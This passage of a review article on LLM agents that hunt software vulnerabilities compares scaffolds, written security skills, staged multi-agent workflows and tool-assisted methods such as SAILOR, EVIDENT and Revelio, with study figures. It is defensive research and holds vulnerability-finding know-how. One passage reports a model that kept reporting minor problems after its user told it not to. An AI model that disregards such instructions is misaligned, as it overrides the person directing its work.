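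The best evidence for dilution comes from smaller tests without agents. In *Representation Matters*, Stoltman, Tang and Cai (2026) asked one model, Qwen3.6-plus, whether 107 C and C++ functions contained a named class of flaw. They presented each function as source code, as graphs of its structure and data flow, or as both. The model was right 53.5 per cent of the time with source code alone, which is close to chance, and 74.4 per cent on average with graphs alone. The best pair of graphs reached 83.2 per cent. Adding source code to the graphs made the prompts 2.4 times as long and lowered accuracy.

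That result favours compact maps, but it has limited bearing on agents. The graphs contained snippets of the code, so the model always saw some of a function's code before judging it. More than half of the cases were integer overflows. The prompts included worked examples only when there was room, so shorter prompts could hold more of them, and the examples may explain some of the gain.

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) added the code of related functions instead, using 509 known flaws that involve more than one function. On the same set of functions, GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 74 per cent when given only the function itself and 54 per cent when also given the functions that function calls. GPT-5 Mini fell from 88 to 77 per cent when given the callers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change,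 while the extra code nearly doubled the cost.

Every function in that test was vulnerable, so the drop could mean that the GPT models became distracted or that they became more cautious. The steady scores of the other two are also hard to interpret. Haiku flagged about 98 per cent of the functions under every condition, but so would a model that flagged nearly everything, vulnerable or not. Neither study shows dilution in a strong agent that chooses what to read. In the Conduit experiment, GPT-5.5 found 84.0 flaws with the project documents and 86.5 without, too small a difference to be evidence of dilution.

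### The agent as a rival explanation

The four models in the Conduit experiment also ran in different agents. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and Composer in Cursor's agent, both polished commercial products. GLM and Gemma ran in mini-SWE-agent, which is deliberately bare and provides little more than a command line. The weaker models may have gained more from a better prompt because their agent gave them less guidance.

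The choice of agent can make a large difference. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write an input that drives a real C or C++ program down a chosen path, one of the skills needed to trigger a memory flaw. With feedback on how close each attempt came, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 23.3 per cent of tasks in Claude Code and 1.7 per cent in Terminus-2, another general-purpose agent. All five models tested in both did better in Claude Code. Ji and colleagues saw no clear pattern like this on VulnGym, perhaps because their agents could only read code, whereas the *SWE-Test* agents had to write, test and correct inputs.

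The security company SRLabs found that a small Qwen model running on a laptop produced about as many findings as GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on two applications, but only with the right scaffolding. The number of findings doesn't show how many were real. Hacktron, which sells its own AI scanner, reported that GPT-5.5 found 89 per cent of the flaws on a list when run in Hacktron's scaffold and 49 per cent in Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 found 46 per cent in the scaffold and 43 per cent in Claude Code. If these figures are right, the same scaffold can help one frontier model a great deal and another much less. Hacktron chose the test and built the winning system, but its result suggests that GPT-5.5's flat score on Conduit applies to the prompts and maps in that experiment, not to scaffolding as a whole.

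Better controls could separate these explanations. Each model would have to run more than twice, in the same agent and with the same budget. Some runs would receive a block of true but irrelevant facts, equal in length to the map. If the irrelevant block lowered the yield, dilution would be a cause. If neither block made a difference, the researchers could check the logs of runs without a map to see whether the agent had opened the functions along each flaw's path. A strong agent that routinely opened them did not need the map, while a weaker one that opened them only with the map would show what the map adds. Galea Curmi and Wilde list an equal-length control among the experiments they have yet to run.

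## Do written security procedures and divided roles improve detection?

Written security procedures helped GPT-5.5 find about a fifth more flaws in smart contracts, programs that manage money on a blockchain. The evidence for other models and other kinds of code is weak. The largest study of such procedures did not test any agent without one, and in the best controlled test most agents rarely or never opened the procedures installed for them. Systems that divide the work among several agents or stages have found many real flaws, but researchers have hardly tested whether they find more than a single agent would.

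### What a skill contains

A skill is a written procedure that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of task. Anthropic released the format in December 2025, and Codex and several other agents now support it. Each skill is a folder with a text file, SKILL.md, that contains a name, a short description and the instructions. The folder may also hold reference documents, report templates or scripts.

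At the start of a task, the agent sees only the name and description of each installed skill, and it reads the full instructions if the description seems to fit. Users can therefore install dozens of skills without filling the prompt, but a skill has little effect if the agent never opens it.

An invented skill for the medical-records service described earlier might look like this:

```
name: ownership-check-audit
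description: Use when reviewing a web service in which users
  might reach other users' data.

1. List every web address that takes a record number, user
   number or file name from the visitor.
2. Follow that value to the query or file it selects. Note
   every check on the way.
3. Decide whether any check compares the record's owner with
   the visitor. Read the callers and the shared login code
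   before you conclude that none does.
4. Write the request that one user would send to read another
   user's record. If you cannot, drop the candidate.
5. Report the entry point, the operation, the path between
   them and the type of flaw, with files and line numbers.
```

The agent picks out suspicious code in step 1, traces the related state in steps 2 and 3, checks the candidate in step 4 and reports it in step 5. An agent following the procedure on the medical-records service would list the address for a record, find only a login check between that address and the database, and write a request in which the owner of record 1041 asks for record 1042.

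Real security skills have much the same structure. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) covers 83 public skills for finding flaws in smart contracts. The typical SKILL.md has 120 lines and a five-stage workflow. Most of the skills include a checklist and rules for spotting suspicious code, and 46 require the agent to validate a flaw in some way before reporting it. Only 19 call for a dedicated analysis tool, such as a static analyser or a fuzzer.

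### 37 skills on 100 Linux kernel flaws

Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026), in *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, tested public skills on the Linux kernel. They gathered 12,402 distinct skills from three marketplaces and used language models to narrow them to 1,460 that look for flaws in source code. Of these, 400 could apply to the kernel, although only 33 fitted it directly and the rest were more general. The researchers sorted the 400 into 50 kinds of procedure and took the most popular suitable skill of each kind, provided it covered at least one class of flaw in the test. This left 37 skills.

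The flaws were 100 kernel CVEs published in June 2026, ten from each of the ten most common classes. For each CVE, Claude Code received a single skill, the complete source code from just before the fix, and the paths of the files the fix changed. It could read other files but had no access to the internet or the change history. Because the prompt named the files, the agent did not have to search the whole kernel.

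Each of the 37 skills ran once on each flaw with each of four models, making 14,800 runs. The agent named the right function in 24.4 per cent of runs, both the right function and the right statement within it in 18.3 per cent, and the right class of flaw in 15.7 per cent. It got all three right in 11.1 per cent and none in 71.2 per cent.

The results varied widely by model:

| Model | Right function | Right class | All three right |
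|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.8% | 27.0% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.5% | 15.3% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.6% | 11.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.7% | 9.0% | 5.5% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead may be partly due to memorization, since the tested version came out on 13 August, several weeks after the last of these CVEs became public.

Every run used a skill, so the study can compare skills with one another but can't show whether any of them is better than no skill. Xue and colleagues also did not report how many false alarms the agents raised.

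### Why bounds errors are easier

Success depended even more on the class of flaw than on the model. Agents got all three parts right for 39.5 per cent of out-of-bounds writes and 29.2 per cent of out-of-bounds reads. The rate was 14.5 per cent for null-pointer dereferences, 11.6 per cent for use-after-free flaws, and below 5 per cent for each of the other six classes, which include memory leaks, race conditions and locking errors. The two out-of-bounds classes made up a fifth of the test but about 62 per cent of the successes.

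The evidence for a bounds error is usually in one place. If a function copies a packet into a 64-byte buffer and takes the length from the packet itself, a reader who sees the copy, the length and the buffer size has nearly everything needed to recognise the flaw. The agents reached the right function for 66.3 per cent of out-of-bounds writes, and in 94 per cent of those runs they also found the right statement.

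Locking errors involve more code. A function that changes a counter without taking a lock is harmless if nothing else can access the counter at that moment. To tell whether it is a flaw, the agent has to find the other functions that use the counter, work out which can run at the same time, and check which lock each one holds. Agents reached the right function in 8.7 per cent of runs on locking errors and the right statement in 1.8 per cent.

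The scoring rule probably lowered some scores too. Among the runs that found the right function and statement, 39.4 per cent named the wrong class. Some of the ten classes overlap, such as use-after-free and "expired pointer dereference", which cover much the same mistake. An agent that found such a flaw and explained it well could still miss full marks by using the wrong label.

### What the better skills had in common

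Across 400 runs of each skill, the share of fully correct runs ranged from 3 per cent for the worst to 15.75 per cent for the best. If all 37 skills were equally good, chance would spread their scores from roughly 8 to 14 per cent, so some of the differences are real. The four best skills scored between 15 and 15.75 per cent, too close together to rank.

Xue and colleagues read the procedures to see what set the best ones apart. The top procedures began with a broad search for candidates, then required a separate reasoning or verification step before counting any as a finding. The best, called plugin-security-audit, started from a scanner's results. Two others used separate stages to propose and check candidates. The weaker procedures more often started with a narrow focus, such as a fixed list of dangerous operations or search terms, and so missed flaws outside it.

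This explanation is plausible and matches the design of Anthropic's searches and DeepSec. But the researchers arrived at it by inspecting the skills after they knew the scores. They did not test it by, for example, removing the verification step from a good skill.

They also had a language model read the logs of the failed runs and assign each failure one main cause. The table shows the most common causes.

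| Main cause of failure | Fault of | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant code was available, but the agent did not analyse it | Agent | 29.3% |
| The skill did not say clearly which related code to cover | Skill | 15.8% |
| The skill had no procedure for reasoning about the kernel | Skill | 15.6% |
| The agent did not connect the facts that made the code unsafe | Agent | 11.7% |
| The agent misread what a function, check or lock does | Agent | 7.6% |
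| The evidence did not support the agent's argument | Agent | 4.9% |
| The agent dropped a candidate before settling the decisive question | Agent | 4.2% |

In one run, the agent noticed that the code would release memory if an operation timed out. It did not work out that the hardware might still be using that memory, so it missed a use-after-free. In another, the agent did a generic review instead of following the checklist the skill relied on, and it never examined the order of events that caused the flaw.

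Only 1.3 per cent of failures came from the agent losing or changing a well-supported finding in the final report. With these skills, the agents mostly failed earlier, by not studying the right code or not understanding it.

The shares are approximate. Graduate students checked a sample of 374 failures and confirmed 80.5 per cent of the model's labels. Two students who independently labelled the same failure agreed 77.8 per cent of the time. Deciding whether the agent or the skill caused a failure is especially subjective, because a more detailed skill might have prompted the agent to analyse the code it ignored.

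### Skills that learn from failed runs

Xue and colleagues then built a system called SKILL-SIF that rewrites a skill on the basis of its failures. They applied it to five of the best skills, using the original 100 flaws as practice material. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did the work, so that the four models in the main study could serve as a separate test. The loop works as follows:

1. The agent runs the current skill on all 100 flaws.
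2. The system compares each report with the known flaw and diagnoses why the unsuccessful runs failed.
3. It groups the diagnoses into recurring lessons, such as a missing investigation step.
4. The model rewrites SKILL.md to take account of the lessons.
5. The agent runs the new version on the same 100 flaws, and the loop starts again.

The loop stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the best score has not improved for two rounds in a row. The researchers keep the version with the highest score.

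On the practice flaws, the five skills together rose from 24 fully correct runs out of 500 to 68. The first rewrite produced 37 of the 44 extra successes. In later rounds, a new version typically lost about as many cases as it gained. For example, the sixth version of plugin-security-audit solved five flaws that the fifth had missed and missed five that the fifth had solved. Some of these changes are probably random variation between runs, so choosing the best of several rounds makes the practice score overstate how well the skill works.

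The researchers tested the original and rewritten skills on 100 new kernel flaws. Across 2,000 runs of each, the share of fully correct runs rose from 6.05 per cent with the original skills to 11.20 per cent with the rewritten ones.

| Model | Original skills | Rewritten skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.6% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.0% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.4% | 4.4% |

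All five skills improved on average, and 15 of the 20 pairings of skill and model improved. The gain is unlikely to be chance, because both versions of each skill were tested on the same flaws and the improvement appears for every model. The paper's headline figure of an eightfold improvement is less representative, because it comes from a single pairing that rose from 2 to 16 successes out of 100. The other three models had scored 5 to 9 with the same original skill.

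Sonnet 5 gained the most and Haiku 4.5 hardly gained at all, so here a better procedure helped the stronger model more than the weaker one. Some of the gain may come from the agents reporting more suspected flaws, but the size of this effect is unclear without a count of false alarms.

### A lower score on new flaws

Four of the five skills had scored 15 per cent or slightly more in the main study. On the new flaws, the original versions of all five skills averaged 6.05 per cent with the same four models.

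Selection explains part of the drop. The top scorers among 37 skills tend to be lucky as well as good, and the luck doesn't carry over to new flaws. But even if the five chosen skills had led only by luck, their scores should have fallen only to about the average of all 37, which was 11.07 per cent on the first set, and they fell well below that.

The new flaws were therefore probably harder. Xue and colleagues do not describe the mix of classes in the new set, and the mix has a large effect. In the main study, the eight classes other than bounds errors averaged about 5 per cent, so a new set with hardly any bounds errors would explain the drop. The models may also have remembered some of the first set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly led Sonnet 5 on that set but had no lead on the new flaws, which could be because memory had helped it or because the mix of flaws was different.

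The comparison between original and rewritten skills is still fair, because both versions ran on the same new flaws. But a single detection rate is a weak measure of a skill, since the rewritten skills scored lower on the new flaws than most of the originals had on the first set.

Even with the rewritten skills, 1,776 of 2,000 runs fell short of a fully correct answer, compared with 1,879 before. The share of failures that the researchers blamed on the skill fell from 8.67 to 0.06 per cent, or from about 163 runs to one. But total failures fell by only 103, so the number blamed on the agent rose by about 60. In those runs, the skill presumably now contained the missing instruction, but the agent still failed. The most common remaining problems were that the agent left code unanalysed or drew conclusions that its evidence did not support.

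### The same agents with and without skills

Gao and colleagues ran the control missing from the kernel study. They tested agents on EVMBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 40 real smart contract audits with 120 known flaws. Each agent worked through the audits once with no skills installed and once with all 83. The instructions were the same in both runs and did not tell the agent to use a skill.

| Agent and model | Audits in which it opened a skill | Flaws found without skills | Flaws found with skills |
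|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 of 40 | 79 | 97 |
| Antigravity, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 of 40 | 47 | 50 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 3 of 40 | 36 | 41 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 40 | 62 | 64 |
| Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 | 34 | 32 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 | 32 | 29 |

The bottom three rows show how much the scores vary by chance. These agents never opened a skill and saw at most the names and descriptions, but their scores still changed by two or three flaws. Only GPT-5.5's gain of 18 is clearly larger than this variation. Gao and colleagues ran that pairing three times, and the agent found 79, 79 and 78 flaws without skills and 97, 95 and 100 with them.

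Gao and colleagues conclude that a skill's benefit depends mainly on the model. They have good evidence that the model affects whether skills are opened. In the same Codex agent, GPT-5.5 opened skills in every audit and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none. But the experiment provides little evidence about how useful the skills would be to models that did not open them. Claude Opus 4.8 might have gained as much as GPT-5.5 if the prompt had told it to read a skill first. In the kernel study, each run had one assigned skill, so the agents did not have to choose whether to read one.

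With skills, GPT-5.5 filed roughly 50 more reports per run and found about 19 more of the known flaws than without them. Over the three pairs of runs, about 32 per cent of its reports matched a known flaw in both cases, so the extra findings did not come from wilder guessing. In the first pair of runs, the version with skills was also about 5 per cent cheaper and 4 per cent faster.

This result contrasts with the Conduit experiment, in which several pages of security advice barely changed the number of flaws GPT-5.5 found. Three differences may explain the contrast. In the smart-contract test, the agent opened about three skills per audit and often chose them to suit the code, such as one for bridges between blockchains and one for rounding errors. Smart contracts also have specialised flaws that a general model may know less well than those of web services. Finally, the skills led GPT-5.5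 to use static analysers more, including Slither in 18 audits, while the Conduit agents could only read code.

The skills may also leak answers. EVMBench's flaws come from real audits, and 12 of the 83 skills contain case studies of past incidents. If some of these describe flaws in the test, the skill would give the agent part of the answer. Gao and colleagues argue that leaks are a smaller concern because they compare each model with itself. That comparison controls for what the model remembers, but not for leaks through the skills, which the model has in only one of the two conditions.

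Tests on general tasks suggest that a skill helps when it supplies something the agent lacks. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that curated skills raised scores by an average of 16.6 percentage points over 87 tasks, and that short procedures worked better than exhaustive documentation. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) found that only a few of 98 public software engineering skills helped. Those few raised scores by up to 17.7 points by supplying steps the agent would otherwise have left out.

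### Dividing the work between roles

A scaffold can give each stage of the work to a different agent instead of giving one agent a longer procedure. In *Security in a Workflow*, Basu and Staron (2026) tested a team with four roles on 25 recent flaws in C programs. For each flaw, the team received the file containing it, and these files ranged from about 700 to 20,000 lines.

The planner is an ordinary program that searches the file for patterns associated with common C flaws and lists places to investigate. The same language model fills the other three roles: the analyser diagnoses the main flaw, the fixer writes a repair, and the verifier judges whether it works. Basu and Staron used three open-weight models, partly because companies they had spoken to were reluctant to send their source code to outside providers. In one version of the workflow, the analyser could also use CodeQL. The table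 shows the results for the best of the three models, Nemotron-Cascade-2, with GPT-5.5 as a baseline.

| Set-up | Flaws detected | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| All four roles | 44% | 19% |
| All four roles, with CodeQL | 31% | 13% |
| No planner | 25% | 13% |
| No planner, with CodeQL | 19% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 baseline | 44% | 44% |

The planner appears to help and CodeQL appears to hurt, but the sample is very small, possibly smaller than the 25 flaws the paper suggests. Percentages of 25 flaws would all be multiples of four, but the table includes 31, 25, 19 and 13. Every figure in the table matches a whole number of flaws out of 16, after rounding. If the table covers 16 flaws, the full workflow detected seven, the version with CodeQL five and the version without a planner four.

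With CodeQL, the analyser found the right region of code slightly more often, in 56 per cent of cases compared with 52 per cent without it, but fewer diagnoses were fully correct. Basu and Staron traced a small number of failures to CodeQL output that misled the analyser. Other failures occurred because the planner missed the relevant pattern, or because the analyser had the right hint but prioritised a different one.

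The planner's benefit comes from a list of hints produced by a pattern search, like the first step of DeepSec, and has little to do with dividing roles among agents. The search patterns cover much the same memory and arithmetic errors as the test. Basu and Staron did not run Nemotron as a single agent with the same hints, so their experiment can't show what the separate roles added.

*EviRepair* (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents at repairing flaws. In its full system, several agents diagnose a flaw and several more write the repair, with an independent check in each stage. This system resolved 73.0 per cent of cases. Replacing the diagnosis team with one agent lowered this to 69.1 per cent, replacing the repair team lowered it to 67.8 per cent, and replacing both lowered it to 60.9 per cent. The loss from replacing both was larger than the two separate losses combined, which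 suggests that each stage could catch errors the other had missed. However, the system began with a known flaw, and dividing roles may help less when agents search for unknown flaws.

### GitHub's staged searches

GitHub's security team built the open-source Taskflow Agent, which runs a series of prompts and stores the results of each in a database for the next. The team first used it to sort through alerts from CodeQL. Each small task checked one common reason for a false alarm, such as whether an outsider could trigger the code. The team split the work this way because a model given one large prompt often skipped some steps. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 3.5, with tools only for fetching and searching files, and found about 30 real flaws.

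GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a later version that searches for flaws without any alerts to start from:

1. The model divides the repository into components. For each one it records the purpose, the places where outside data enters and what an ordinary user may do.
2. It suggests types of flaw that are likely in each component, without checking them. The team had to forbid checking explicitly, because the model kept starting to audit its own suggestions.
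3. In a fresh session, the model audits each suggestion against the code. It must describe a realistic attack with files and line numbers, and the prompt says that there may be no flaw at all.

The second and third stages use the same model, but during the audit the model treats the suggestions as unverified alerts from someone else. GitHub ran this search with GPT-5 models on more than 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users.

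| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suggestions | 1,003 |
| Judged real by the audit | 139 |
| Left after merging duplicates | 91 |
| – false alarms on manual review | 20 |
| – real but of low severity | 52 |
| – serious enough to report | 19 |

78 per cent of the merged findings described a real problem, and 21 per cent were worth a maintainer's time by GitHub's standards. The team has since searched more repositories and reported over 80 flaws in total. Nobody checked the 864 suggestions that the audit rejected, so the number of real flaws among them is unknown.

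Some findings required understanding what each user should be allowed to do. In Outline, a document-sharing program, anyone who could edit a document could also grant administrator rights over it to a group, because the code checked for permission to update the document instead of permission to manage its users. Editors could therefore make themselves administrators through a group they belonged to. An agent that looked only for missing checks would have missed this flaw, because a check was present.

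GitHub concludes that language models are particularly good at finding logic errors. Its main evidence is that the audit upheld 25 per cent of suggestions about business logic, compared with 14 per cent overall. But that is only 6 suggestions out of 24, and chance alone would produce a share that high about one time in ten. Both percentages also reflect the model's own verdicts before human review. Access-control flaws are better evidence, since the audit upheld 38 of them, more than the next two categories combined.

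Neither GitHub nor Mandiant, Google's security company, has compared its staged agents with a single prompt on the same repositories. Mandiant uses chains of agents to search source code. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that Mandiant's system found over 100 verified high-severity flaws in two days, during an investigation into stolen company code. Both companies' results are good evidence that staged agents can find serious flaws, but a single agent with the same budget might have found many of them too.

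Dividing the work into stages makes it easy to add specialised knowledge. In *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (2026), Stubbings describes adapting GitHub's workflow to phone apps. He added steps that distinguish an app's entry points from those of web or desktop programs, and prompts about flaws in the messages that apps send one another. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub's AI agent found 24 Android app vulnerabilities* (2026), one of the flaws he found let any app on a phone secretly change the settings of OsmAnd, a navigation app with over 10 million downloads, and so track its user's routes. The model was worse at judging severity than at finding flaws. It kept reporting minor problems after Stubbings told it not to, and it sometimes overlooked a safeguard that made an attack harmless, so a person who knows mobile apps still has to review every finding.

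## Do static analysers, fuzzers and running the code help?

Tools help agents most with memory errors, because running the program under a sanitizer can show whether a suspected flaw is real. Static analysers find few known flaws by themselves, but a model can use their long lists of warnings to produce reproducible crashes. The systems with the largest reported gains also made many more attempts than the agents they beat, so the tools explain only part of the improvement. For flaws that cause no crash, such as a missing ownership check, these tools add little unless somebody first builds a way to detect them.

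### Who proposes and who confirms

Static analysers used alone do badly on the tests that agents find hard. *Antares* (2026) reports results for several of them on the 500 tasks that Priyanshu and colleagues assembled. GPT-5.5 found 22 per cent of the files that needed repair in these tasks. Semgrep with its default rules found 15.5 per cent, but about nine in ten of the files it flagged were wrong. Restricting Semgrep to rules for the right class of flaw cut the share it found to 7.1 per cent, because its rules cover only some classes. CodeQL found 3 per cent. In *AgenticVulHunter* (2026), an agent scored 18.4 per cent on a combined measure, against 3.7 per cent for Semgrep and less than 1 per cent for CodeQL and Snyk.

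Hybrid systems therefore divide the work. An analyser can scan millions of lines with little compute and list every place that fits a suspicious pattern. A model reads the code around each place, works out what conditions would make it dangerous, and writes an input or a test program. Running the code then shows whether it fails.

Before the current models existed, Google's Naptime project and its successor, Big Sleep, had agents suggest a flaw, write an input to trigger it and check the result with a sanitizer. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence, dates Big Sleep's first reports of previously unknown flaws in real software to 2024. In IRIS, which Ziyang Li, Saikat Dutta and Mayur Naik presented in 2025, the model instead worked out which functions in a project act as sources and sinks, and CodeQL used that list to trace the data between them. IRIS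 did not run the code to confirm what it found.

### From 87,385 suspicions to 379 crashes

Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues built SAILOR, which combines static analysis, an LLM and symbolic execution (*Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery*, 2026). They ran it on ten C and C++ projects totalling 6.8 million lines of code.

Symbolic execution can rarely start at the beginning of a large program, because the number of possible paths grows too quickly. It needs a test harness (different from the "harness" around a model), which is a small program that prepares the data one function needs and calls it directly. Experts have usually written these by hand, but SAILOR has a model write them.

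One of the paper's examples comes from binutils, a set of tools for building programs. A function in its linker copies a block of data into a buffer after checking that both addresses exist, but it never checks that the block fits. SAILOR handled the case as follows:

1. CodeQL ran 34 queries for memory errors, 21 of them custom, and flagged the copy.
2. SAILOR collected the location, the nearby function calls, the build settings and a safety rule, here that the copy must not be longer than either buffer.
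3. GPT-5 read the surrounding source code and wrote a test harness. The harness set up a 16-byte buffer, left the length of the copy unknown and replaced irrelevant code with simple stand-ins.
4. The symbolic execution engine KLEE searched for a length that breaks the rule and found 17. When a harness failed to compile or never reached the copy, the model received the error and tried again, for up to 60 turns.
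5. SAILOR put the values that KLEE had found into an ordinary test program, linked it to the unmodified project and ran it under a sanitizer. It counted a flaw only if the crash occurred in the project's own code.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Places flagged by CodeQL | 87,385 |
| Places where KLEE found a triggering input | 1,345 |
| Crashes in the replay | 421 |
| Distinct places in the code | 379 |

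The model examined fewer candidates than the first number suggests. In binutils, SAILOR discarded 17,880 of CodeQL's 19,140 findings before the model saw them, mostly because they were in test code, command-line tools and similar files. The researchers give the filtered number only for binutils.

SAILOR confirmed crashes in seven of the ten projects. In OpenSSL, none of the harnesses compiled, because the library's functions need elaborate setup that the model could not work out. SAILOR also confirmed nothing in curl or SQLite, for similar reasons. These three projects used 37 per cent of the experiment's 2.3 billion tokens.

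### How strong was the competition?

Shafiuzzaman and colleagues ran several alternatives on the same projects and put their results through the same replay.

| Method | Model | Flaws reported | Flaws confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAILOR | GPT-5 | 1,345 | 379 |
| SAILOR without CodeQL's candidates | GPT-5 | 276 | 31 |
| Claude Code with the whole project | Claude Opus 4.6 | 430 | 12 |
| Model reading one file at a time | GPT-5 | 1,781 | 5 |
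| Model sorting CodeQL's findings | GPT-5 | 1,363 | 2 |
| KLEE with harnesses a model wrote in one attempt | GPT-5 | 86 | 0 |
| KLEE with harnesses from people | none | 19 | 0 |

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the two rows in which a model only read code are weak evidence about current models. Claude Opus 4.6 was a strong choice at the time. Anthropic had used it to find more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source projects, so a total of 12 looks suspiciously low.

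The number of attempts probably explains much of the gap. Claude Code had one session per project, with no limit on its length, and chose where to look and when to stop. It reported nothing in FFmpeg, and all 11 of its SQLite crashes hit the same line. SAILOR started a fresh session for every candidate. Anthropic's searches, which started an agent for each file, were closer to SAILOR's method than to this baseline. Claude Code found six flaws in OpenSSL and SQLite, where SAILOR found none, and was the only method to find 11 of its 12 flaws.

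The researchers also tested SAILOR with one part removed at a time. Without CodeQL's candidates, it found 31 flaws instead of 379, but the model also had one session per source file instead of one per candidate, so the missing candidates may not explain the whole drop. None of the 31 flaws were among the 379. In the XML library libxml2, the version without CodeQL found 20 flaws and the full system found 11. A list of candidates evidently directs the model to some flaws and away from others.

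The feedback loop looks essential. When GPT-5 had to write a harness in one attempt, 81 per cent of the harnesses failed to compile, often because the model had invented functions, and none led to a confirmed flaw. The choice of model mattered less. On one project, libtiff, SAILOR confirmed 12 flaws with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 14 with GPT-5.

It is also doubtful that all 379 are security flaws. The replay calls internal functions directly with data prepared by the test program, so a crash does not show that an attacker could deliver that data. In the binutils example, the replay crashed on an illegal read some 400 lines from the copy that CodeQL had flagged, possibly because the test program had set up the function's data wrongly. Fuzzers reproduced 251 of the 421 crashes, but only after the researchers had supplied the crashing values. The researchers were still reporting the flaws when they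 published, and they do not say whether maintainers confirmed any of them.

### Letting the analyser reject

In SAILOR's comparison, GPT-5 was poor at sorting CodeQL's findings by reading them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, on that job with 200 static-analyser warnings about Android device drivers. Of these, 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. When GPT-5.5 decided which warnings to drop, it dropped 11 to 18 of the real bugs, depending on the method.

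An earlier model-based filter and a human reviewer both dismissed a warning about a real bug in a driver. The driver rejects any number above 16, then uses the number to limit writes to a 16-entry array. The check fails, despite looking sufficient, because the number is a 64-bit value that the code later truncates to 32 bits, so a huge negative number can pass the check and become 17.

In EVIDENT, a system by Li and colleagues, the model writes a small program containing the code relevant to a warning and its surroundings. A precise analyser called Frama-C, rather than the model, then determines whether any possible input can cause the reported error. This could still miss a bug if the model assumed, for example, that the input is always between 0 and 16, so EVIDENT sets the relevant inputs to their full range and checks that the program still covers the path in the original warning. EVIDENT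 keeps the warning if anything remains unresolved.

With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 real bugs. With three other models it removed at least 78 false alarms and no real bugs. It was slightly less accurate overall than the filters in which GPT-5.5 decided which warnings to keep, because it kept more false alarms. For a security team, reading some extra warnings is usually better than missing a bug. Forty bugs are too few to show that EVIDENT never drops one, since a filter that loses 7 per cent of real bugs would still keep all 40 about one time in twenty.

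### Requiring a working input

*Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addressed the main doubt about SAILOR. Its system accepts a memory flaw only if an input to one of the project's existing test programs triggers a sanitizer. These programs stand in for what an outsider can reach, so the system rejects crashes that require a direct call to an internal function. A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads each file several times and proposes flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tries up to five times to trigger each of the five best proposals.

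Hou and colleagues compared Revelio with general-purpose agents on 100 known flaws from CyberGym. They told every system which file contained the flaw, and prompted the general-purpose agents to follow the same two stages as Revelio. The total costs in the table are approximate, calculated from the published cost per flaw.

| System | Known flaws found | All confirmed flaws | Claims that failed the check | Total cost |
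|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) | 69 | 175 | 0% | $1,590 |
| Claude Code (mostly Opus 4.7) | 53 | 55 | 49% | $890 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 39 | 39 | 60% | $350 |
| Sorcar (Opus 4.7) | 31 | 31 | 28% | $190 |

Revelio found more flaws with weaker models, but it spent nearly twice as much as Claude Code and more than four times as much as Codex. Some of its lead therefore comes from extra searching, especially in the count of all flaws, where an agent that stops after its first discovery does badly. Revelio has a zero in the fourth column because it discards any claim it cannot prove.

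A smaller test used Sonnet 4.6 throughout. The model found 6 flaws with a bare prompt, 7 with a prompt that described the two stages, 11 when the prompt also demanded a written list of suspicions, and 14 when Revelio's program enforced the stages. Recall of the known flaws was 60 per cent with all three prompts and 80 per cent when the program enforced the stages. The full system also had the lowest cost per flaw, though the counts are small.

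Revelio then searched seven projects that fuzzers had been testing continuously for five to eight years. It found 19 previously unknown memory flaws for about $300, and maintainers fixed 10 of them within about two weeks. One flaw had been in the image library OpenEXR for ten years. Reaching it requires an otherwise valid file in which an entry longer than 255 bytes is followed by one shorter than two bytes. Random changes to a file rarely produce that combination, but a model can read the conditions in the code.

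### What feedback adds

The *SWE-Test* benchmark isolates the value of running the code. In each task, Shi and colleagues ask an agent to write an input that makes a program reach a particular branch, a point where the code chooses between two paths. The target branches need not be dangerous. A fuzzer had already reached all of them, so each task has a solution.

Each agent attempted the same 60 branches in 16 C and C++ programs under two conditions. In one, it had the source code but no way to check its input. In the other, it could use a checker to find out whether its input made execution reach the right function and take the right branch. The table shows the number of successes in Claude Code.

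| Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 25 |
| Kimi-K3 | 15 | 21 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 9 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 21 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 5 | 21 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1 | 14 |

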